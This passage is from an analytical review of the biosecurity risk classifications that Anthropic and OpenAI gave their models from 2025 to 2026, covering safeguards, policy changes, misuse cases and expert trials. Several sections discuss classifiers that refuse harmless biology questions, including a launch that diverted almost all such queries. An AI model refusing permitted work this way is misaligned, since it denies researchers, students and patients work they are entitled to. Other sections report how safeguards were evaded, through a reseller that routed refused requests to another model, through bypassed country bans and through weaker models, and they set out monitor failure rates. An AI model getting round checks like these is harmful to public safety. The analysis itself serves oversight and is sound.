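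The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published a much warmer review, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. In it, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and inviting outside testers. She also approved of its plan to look for patterns of misuse over time. OpenAI had concluded that an attacker would need to question the model repeatedly for weeks or months, which gives a monitoring system many chances to detect misuse.

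Teran's review and Stein-Perlman's are compatible. She mainly judged whether OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT Agent were sensible, while he also asked whether OpenAI treated similar models consistently. But Teran relied on OpenAI's description of its safeguards, and she left open how well they would resist attack, how fast OpenAI would detect misuse, and how it would vet researchers who needed fuller access. The praise in her title is also generous, since Anthropic had taken a similar step eight weeks earlier.

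### Commitments changed before the threshold

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had dropped a promise just as it came due. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely reported that the policy in force in May 2025 no longer contained this promise.

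An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company also told Lovely that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He accepted this and corrected his article, but pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was approaching ASL-4. The 2025 policy did not describe them.

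The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Anthropic did test Opus 4 against its ASL-4 threshold and published many of the results in the system card. But it had not publicly defined those tests in advance, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen its cutoffs before seeing the scores. A reader of Lovely's article also pointed out that Anthropic had not said Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, only that it was treating the model as if it might have, so the old promise may not technically have applied. A company can therefore use precautionary wording to avoid obligations that depend on a definite finding.

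On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk from amateurs. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says Anthropic probably made the change because it could not meet the old standard. The timing makes this plausible, but Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that it did not want to keep.

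In response to the general complaint that it could rewrite its promises, Anthropic pointed to its procedure for changing them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This makes changes more deliberate, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its governance structure.

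In February 2026, Anthropic stopped implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, Williams and Freund found this worrying at first, but came to prefer an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it would probably break. They also noted that Anthropic had kept its ASL-3 protections. In a discussion quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the old policy was unworkable, but said that Anthropic should therefore never have published it.

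This affects how much confidence people can place in a precaution that Anthropic designed, can change and checks itself. It doesn't change how capable Opus 4 is in biology.

### Protections short of the standard

Critics also asked whether the new safeguards were good enough. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with outlining a reasonable plan and publishing decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but says neither had made a complete case for safety.

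OpenAI's head of safety systems told Axios that the company needed "near perfection". A month later, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Agent's training prevented unsafe answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and that its monitor caught 84% of a third set. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of harmful requests would get through, using the lower training figure (12% of 16%). But prompts that get past one layer may be more likely to get past the other.

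At a 2% failure rate, an attacker who needs hundreds of answers would set off the monitor many times, and OpenAI could suspend the account long before they finished, but one who needs only an answer or two has a much better chance of going unnoticed.

Anthropic acknowledged a similar weakness in its report on the new protections, writing that they were weaker against threats for which "relatively small amounts of guidance" would be enough. It thought such threats less likely, and its interpretation of the ASL-3 Standard did not require strong assurance against them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the safeguards mainly aim to stop people extracting long chains of useful information. But a short piece of advice can matter a great deal. In Active Site's trial, for example, many participants failed at cloning because they chose the wrong pieces of DNA.

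The safeguards were also narrow in the weapons they covered. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported for TIME that the company did not try to block help with every biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it concentrated on "the most pernicious", meaning those that might cause a pandemic. This approach blocks fewer legitimate users, but Anthropic's threshold is not limited to pandemics.

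Security was harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic at least named the kinds of thief it aimed to stop, while OpenAI listed measures such as access controls and limits on outgoing data without saying whom they would keep out. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses, based on what OpenAI did not say, that the company was slightly above the second of RAND's five security levels, when the third would have been appropriate.

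In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka thought a determined executive at one of those companies could probably get hold of the weights.

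Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, a senior security officer, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario, because the May revision had excluded insiders with privileged access. Habryka objected that "insider" normally means someone who works for Anthropic. Karnofsky disagreed but said he would push for clearer wording.

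Karnofsky's stronger argument was that the standard is meant to keep the model away from individuals and small terrorist groups. A cloud company that secretly copied a rival's model would commit a serious commercial crime, but it would have little reason to give the copy to a terrorist. Habryka himself did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. His evidence therefore better supports the claim that the policy was badly written than the claim that a novice could obtain Opus 4's weights.

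### Interviews and documents

Company staff sometimes sounded more certain in public than in their documents. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic's modelling suggested "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu" might be possible. The system card named no such outcome and reported that every participant in the planning trial had made critical errors.

In the same interview, however, Kaplan said that Anthropic was not "claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He said the model was close enough to the threshold that the company could not rule the risk out, which matches the card. But Anthropic has not published the modelling behind his more vivid remark, so the public cannot check it.

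Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, went further when ChatGPT Agent came out. In a social media post quoted in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that models might have offered nothing beyond an internet search in 2024, but that this was "definitely not true today" and the risk was "very real". He added that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. His colleague Keren Gu repeated OpenAI's official wording about a lack of definitive evidence.

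Barak's two statements can both be true, because a risk can be real even when the harm is uncertain. His claim about internet search had some support, since people with Opus 4 wrote much better plans in a trial than people with only the internet. But OpenAI had published no comparable trial of its own model without safeguards. Barak cited the company's evaluations and experts, and their findings were more mixed than "very real" suggests.

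Reporters could easily miss that OpenAI's High classification was a precaution. Nolan said it "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had applied the label without establishing this. People will often make this mistake when the same label covers both models known to be dangerous and models that might be.

### The accusation of marketing

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger because it benefits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. In November Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Sacks was responding to an essay by one of Anthropic's founders, and LeCun to the company's report on an AI-assisted hacking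 campaign. Neither was discussing the biological decisions, but their charge would apply to those too if it were right.

A simpler version of the charge is that when companies warn about a model's dangerous abilities, they also advertise how capable it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their precautions alongside a new product. Claude was already bringing in more than $2 billion a year, according to Perrigo.

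But the companies also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and they annoy customers whose harmless questions they block. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic "really" did not want to affect customers. Under Anthropic's policy, finding that a model needed ASL-3 protections could also have delayed its release if the protections were not ready. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic later gave for rewriting the policy was that the company had a motive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, which could trigger costly measures or even a pause.

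The marketing explanation also doesn't fit some of the companies' choices well. OpenAI had the highest published score on the VCT in April 2025 and could have advertised o3 as its first High model, but placed it below the High threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

A company's incentive to exaggerate a risk probably depends on how much the precaution costs. A narrow classifier affects few customers, so a company may gain more in reputation than it loses in sales. A pause would cost far more, so companies have little reason to exaggerate a risk to justify one. The charge that the warnings were marketing is therefore more plausible for the 2025 decisions than it would be for a decision to withhold a model. But a company can profit from a correct warning, so a marketing motive is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Outsiders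 can judge the danger better from evidence the companies did not produce, such as the VCT and Active Site's trial.

### Acting before proof

Righetti supports early safeguards even though the laboratory trial he helped run found no significant effect on its main measure. Writing for METR, he argues that a company should start building safeguards well before they must work reliably, because classifiers for dangerous biology probably take teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for a trial to show a serious risk would then have to delay its model or release it with untested protection.

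Righetti also expects that using safeguards early will make them better and less burdensome. Developers can learn from attacks and customers' complaints, and so get their models to refuse fewer harmless questions. Anthropic had given a similar reason for activating ASL-3 early.

His argument depends on the company controlling access to its model. Such a company can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. It cannot tighten them once it has published the model's weights, so developers of open models need to be more certain about the risk before release.

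Much of the burden of restricting access falls on legitimate researchers. OpenAI chose to withhold detailed steps and laboratory troubleshooting from the general public on subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering. A student or a scientist new to a technique might need that help. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller access, but that helps only people whose institution has applied and qualified.

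Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop harmless people when attackers are rare. If a classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and one biology conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, it will block more than 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one it catches. These figures are invented, but any realistic number of attackers would give a similarly lopsided result. The classifier can still be worthwhile, because a refusal usually delays a researcher, while a successful attack could kill a great many people.

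Safeguards can greatly limit legitimate work, as they did with a later model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85%, which helped patients, students and doctors. But Anthropic still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

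The episode is mixed evidence for Righetti's argument. As he would expect, Anthropic improved the classifier within weeks by rewriting its rules and retraining it. But even after more than a year of experience with ASL-3, Anthropic imposed a very broad block that affected biologists when it released a more capable model. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

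The balance between precaution and the burden on scientists was more favourable in 2025. Anthropic's first classifiers targeted a narrow range of material, though the company admitted that they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Neither company published how many legitimate biology questions its safeguards had refused, so reviewers could examine the case for precaution in much more detail than how the safeguards affected scientists' work.

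## Recorded misuse and tests of later models

By December 2026, people had been using Claude Opus 4 and its successors for more than 18 months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology chapter describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before.

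### The five cases

| Research | User | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Customer of a resale platform, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the application, but not later editing |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Researcher with a credible institution | Kept the work on weaker models |
| Grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity | Customer of a reseller, at a state-associated laboratory | Nothing; Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
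| Catalogue and computer design of venom toxins | Researcher in a state-supported programme | Very little |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Researcher in a national programme | Very little |

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. They had bypassed its ban on use in certain countries, which it does not name.

The application for the mosquito-borne virus proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. After a classifier blocked it in May 2026, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's written results.

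The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, mostly about planning experiments and analysing data. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited, mainly clerical help.

In May 2025, Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Someone with scientific training, and probably with access to virus samples, had therefore used the less protected model for worrying research and apparently gained little. This supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently, but only weakly, because Anthropic itself estimated how much the model helped, and an expert needs different help from a novice.

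In the two toxin cases, the classifier allowed most of the work by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, but these scientists were designing new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect a user's intentions in such work, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

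### What the cases reveal about novices

The cases contain almost no evidence about novices. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel examples, and in biology it deliberately reported on users who could make dangerous work look legitimate. It believes that open talk of causing harm is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, but it published no such conversations. It also did not report how many untrained people had requests blocked by the classifiers. That number would be more relevant to the 2025 decisions than any of the five cases.

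Anthropic looked for more activity of the same kind in 30 days of use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search gives some idea of how unusual the five cases were among state-linked scientists, but not of how often amateurs try to misuse Claude.

In the chapter, Anthropic wrote that tests of Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had clearly shown them to be "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That threshold is higher than the one behind the 2025 ASL-3 decision, which concerns people with basic training, so the finding is not a verdict on that decision. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* omitted the reference to a sophisticated user, so its readers could think that Anthropic had cleared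 its 2025 models altogether.

### How outsiders read the report

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, warned against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that the viruses involved already threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. The users' efforts to hide could indicate a weapons programme, or only that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert similarly said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

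Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who read the report before publication, saw it as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly seeking advanced AI. She and Koblentz differ mainly over the users' motives, which cannot be determined from the published details. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

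Some commentary overstated the evidence. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina introduced the cases as proof that people were already trying to use AI to do harm, which Anthropic had not claimed. She had better support for her point that Claude had only sped up the users' access to knowledge, and that someone would still have to do the physical work. According to the subtitle of Gounder's article, Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats", but the safeguards let most of the work proceed in three of the five cases.

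Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. He was more troubled that this work was voluntary, since no US policy requires developers to test their models for such risks. This also limits what anyone can infer from the record, because a company that does not look for misuse, or does not publish what it finds, will appear to have none.

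Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers routinely getting round its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". Such evasion is a reason to restrict access to capable models, but not the one the company gave in 2025.

### Why a lack of attacks proves little

No biological attack aided by an AI model is publicly known. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it barely helps to choose between more moderate estimates of risk.

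Righetti put the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group at 0.15% without more capable AI and about 1.0% with it. The chance of 18 months without such an epidemic is 99.8% at the lower rate and 98.5% at the higher. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore still give the higher one a 49.7% chance after 18 months without one. It would take about 350 years without such an epidemic to make the lower rate 20 times as likely as the higher.

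Counting attacks instead of epidemics provides slightly more evidence. Righetti's central inputs imply that the annual chance of someone releasing a virus is about 0.8% without more capable AI and about 5.6% with it. After 18 months with no release, someone who initially gave the higher figure a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 48%. Failed attempts would be more common and therefore more informative, but many would never become public.

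Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. The lack of attacks could mean that no novice asked for serious help, that some asked and the classifiers stopped them, or that the model answered but its advice was useless. It therefore doesn't show that the model would be harmless without safeguards.

The bird flu case partly shows what the safeguards changed, because the researcher had to use weaker models. But Anthropic could only estimate how much more a stronger model would have helped. The platform that sent refused requests to another model might have provided a better comparison, but Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model received them or whether it answered. To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, researchers have to remove them under controlled conditions.

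### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has run several trials since the 2025 decisions. In those reported in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the participants were biologists with doctorates or equivalent expertise. In one exercise, they had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make, but they did no laboratory work. Deloitte, which had graded Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, designed the task and the marking scheme. The graders also counted how many of 18 possible critical failures occurred, each of which would ruin the whole procedure.

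Anthropic published results for three models in the Opus 4.5 card, in November 2025. Dividing each score by the reported ratio gives the approximate score of the group that had only the internet:

| Model | Score with the model | Score with the internet only | Ratio | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | about 31% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | about 27% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
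| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | about 34% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Ten people used Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet. Both groups had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic says the extra time probably explains why the internet-only group scored higher than the one in the earlier trial. The longer deadline therefore accounts for part of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had not released to the public. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. They could work for up to 16 hours over three days. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, though a comparison group of six is very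 small. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to devise a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They found technical gaps in even the best plans and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. By contrast, Anthropic says that real experts in the field could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

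These results make it unlikely that Opus 4 could have guided a novice through the hardest work in 2025. Biologists who used it still made more than eight fatal mistakes on average in a written protocol, and a novice would presumably have made at least as many. But Anthropic had chosen a difficult virus because it was testing for a higher threshold. An attacker might attempt something easier, and would have months rather than a few days to find and correct mistakes.

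Another result from the Mythos Preview trial points in the opposite direction. Anthropic had the model write the protocol five times alone, with extra tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those written by biologists using the model. The biologists' training seems to have added little to the written protocol. If so, a novice who handed the task to the model might get a document almost as good, but would be less able to find the mistakes in it. Five attempts are too few to establish this, and Anthropic did not test novices.

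### A moving mark

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that either a ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures would indicate an important increase in capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just short of the threshold. For the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic dropped the ratio and required an average below 1.8 critical failures. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far above the new one.

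The new mark is easier to justify, because a protocol with even one critical failure will probably not work. Anthropic had also called the old marks highly conservative and said it might change them. But an outsider who expected a result below 4.5 to count as a warning would have found that it no longer did.

In November 2025 Anthropic used the exercise as a test for ASL-4, which concerned state weapons programmes. By April 2026 it listed the exercise as a test of help with known biological weapons, the subject of the threshold for people with basic training. Anthropic reasoned that a model must be able to give the guidance of a typical expert before it can help a novice much.

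The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview had reached the lower threshold came from interviews with the model rather than the trials. More than a dozen specialists questioned it and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic had decided that this score would be a meaningful signal of capability at that threshold. Several specialists thought the model helped most in the areas the user knew least about, but one cautioned that people may just not notice mistakes outside their own field.

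OpenAI has also relied on experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading specialists in pandemic science used GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it brief, open-ended requests to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who was looking for ideas, and found it weak at devising new threats. The exercise is poor evidence about OpenAI's High threshold because that threshold concerns help with known threats, and because experts cannot easily forget what they know when imitating a novice.

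SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap. SecureBio was more concerned that an early version, with the separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA manufacturers' checks. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

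### The current classifications

Both companies still treat their leading models as potentially dangerous in the hands of novices. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for helping people with basic training, now called CB-1. The company treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 because the model is more capable than earlier ones that it "conservatively" treated the same way. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Opus 5 but does not think the model has reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new kinds of weapon.

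Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for its later Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold but criticised Anthropic for relying too heavily on a few experts' judgement.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used language similar to its 2025 announcements, writing that it was "treating" all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, are also rated High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capability, so the company still uses both levels.

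### The provisional judgements of 2025

Neither company appears to have confirmed or withdrawn its original judgement. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if more testing showed the model didn't need them, but it has published no such finding. When it released Opus 4.5 that November, it said it had applied ASL-3 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities", which sounds more definite than its wording for Opus 4. By April 2026 it was again writing that it was hard to be confident about the threshold, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model.

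In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 page (2025) still included the sentence about lacking "definitive evidence". This is only weak evidence of the company's current view, because developers seldom update old announcements.

The companies now have little reason to settle whether a model has actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that this matters less once the protections are in place, so it may discuss the point in less detail. A large trial with novices would be expensive and might not change how the company releases its models. Anthropic's more elaborate tests now mostly concern CB-2.

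This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it makes a provisional judgement permanent without anyone deciding that it should be. It also leaves critics of the 2025 decisions without an answer, and nobody has an obvious incentive to find out whether Opus 4 ever needed its protections.

### Changes to the thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds when it adopted the third version of its policy in February 2026. It kept the central phrase about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, as well as the comparison with the tools of 2023. But the new threshold, CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the old one also included radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-1 also requires the weapons to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped a novice make a crude weapon with a limited effect might have met the 2025 threshold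 but would not meet CB-1.

Anthropic also stopped using AI Safety Levels to name thresholds, though it still uses them to name sets of protections. Its system cards now focus less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on estimating overall risk. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview in April and "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5 in July.

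The higher threshold has changed more. In the Opus 4.5 card, it covered help for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic wrote that current models were significantly far from this threshold, but that ruling out that Opus 4.5 had reached it was "less clear" than it would like. By April 2026, the threshold covered significant help for expert-backed teams trying to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

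Anthropic then admitted that on a very literal reading of the text, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help, simply by making them more productive. It said it had not meant this danger and would probably revise the text. By July, a model had to be able to replace the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

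The July wording is clearer and probably closer to what Anthropic had always intended. Anthropic's own models also no longer cross the threshold when it is read literally. Anthropic has not clarified "significantly help" in the novice threshold, which is equally vague, so it can keep treating its models as CB-1 without saying how much help would count as significant.
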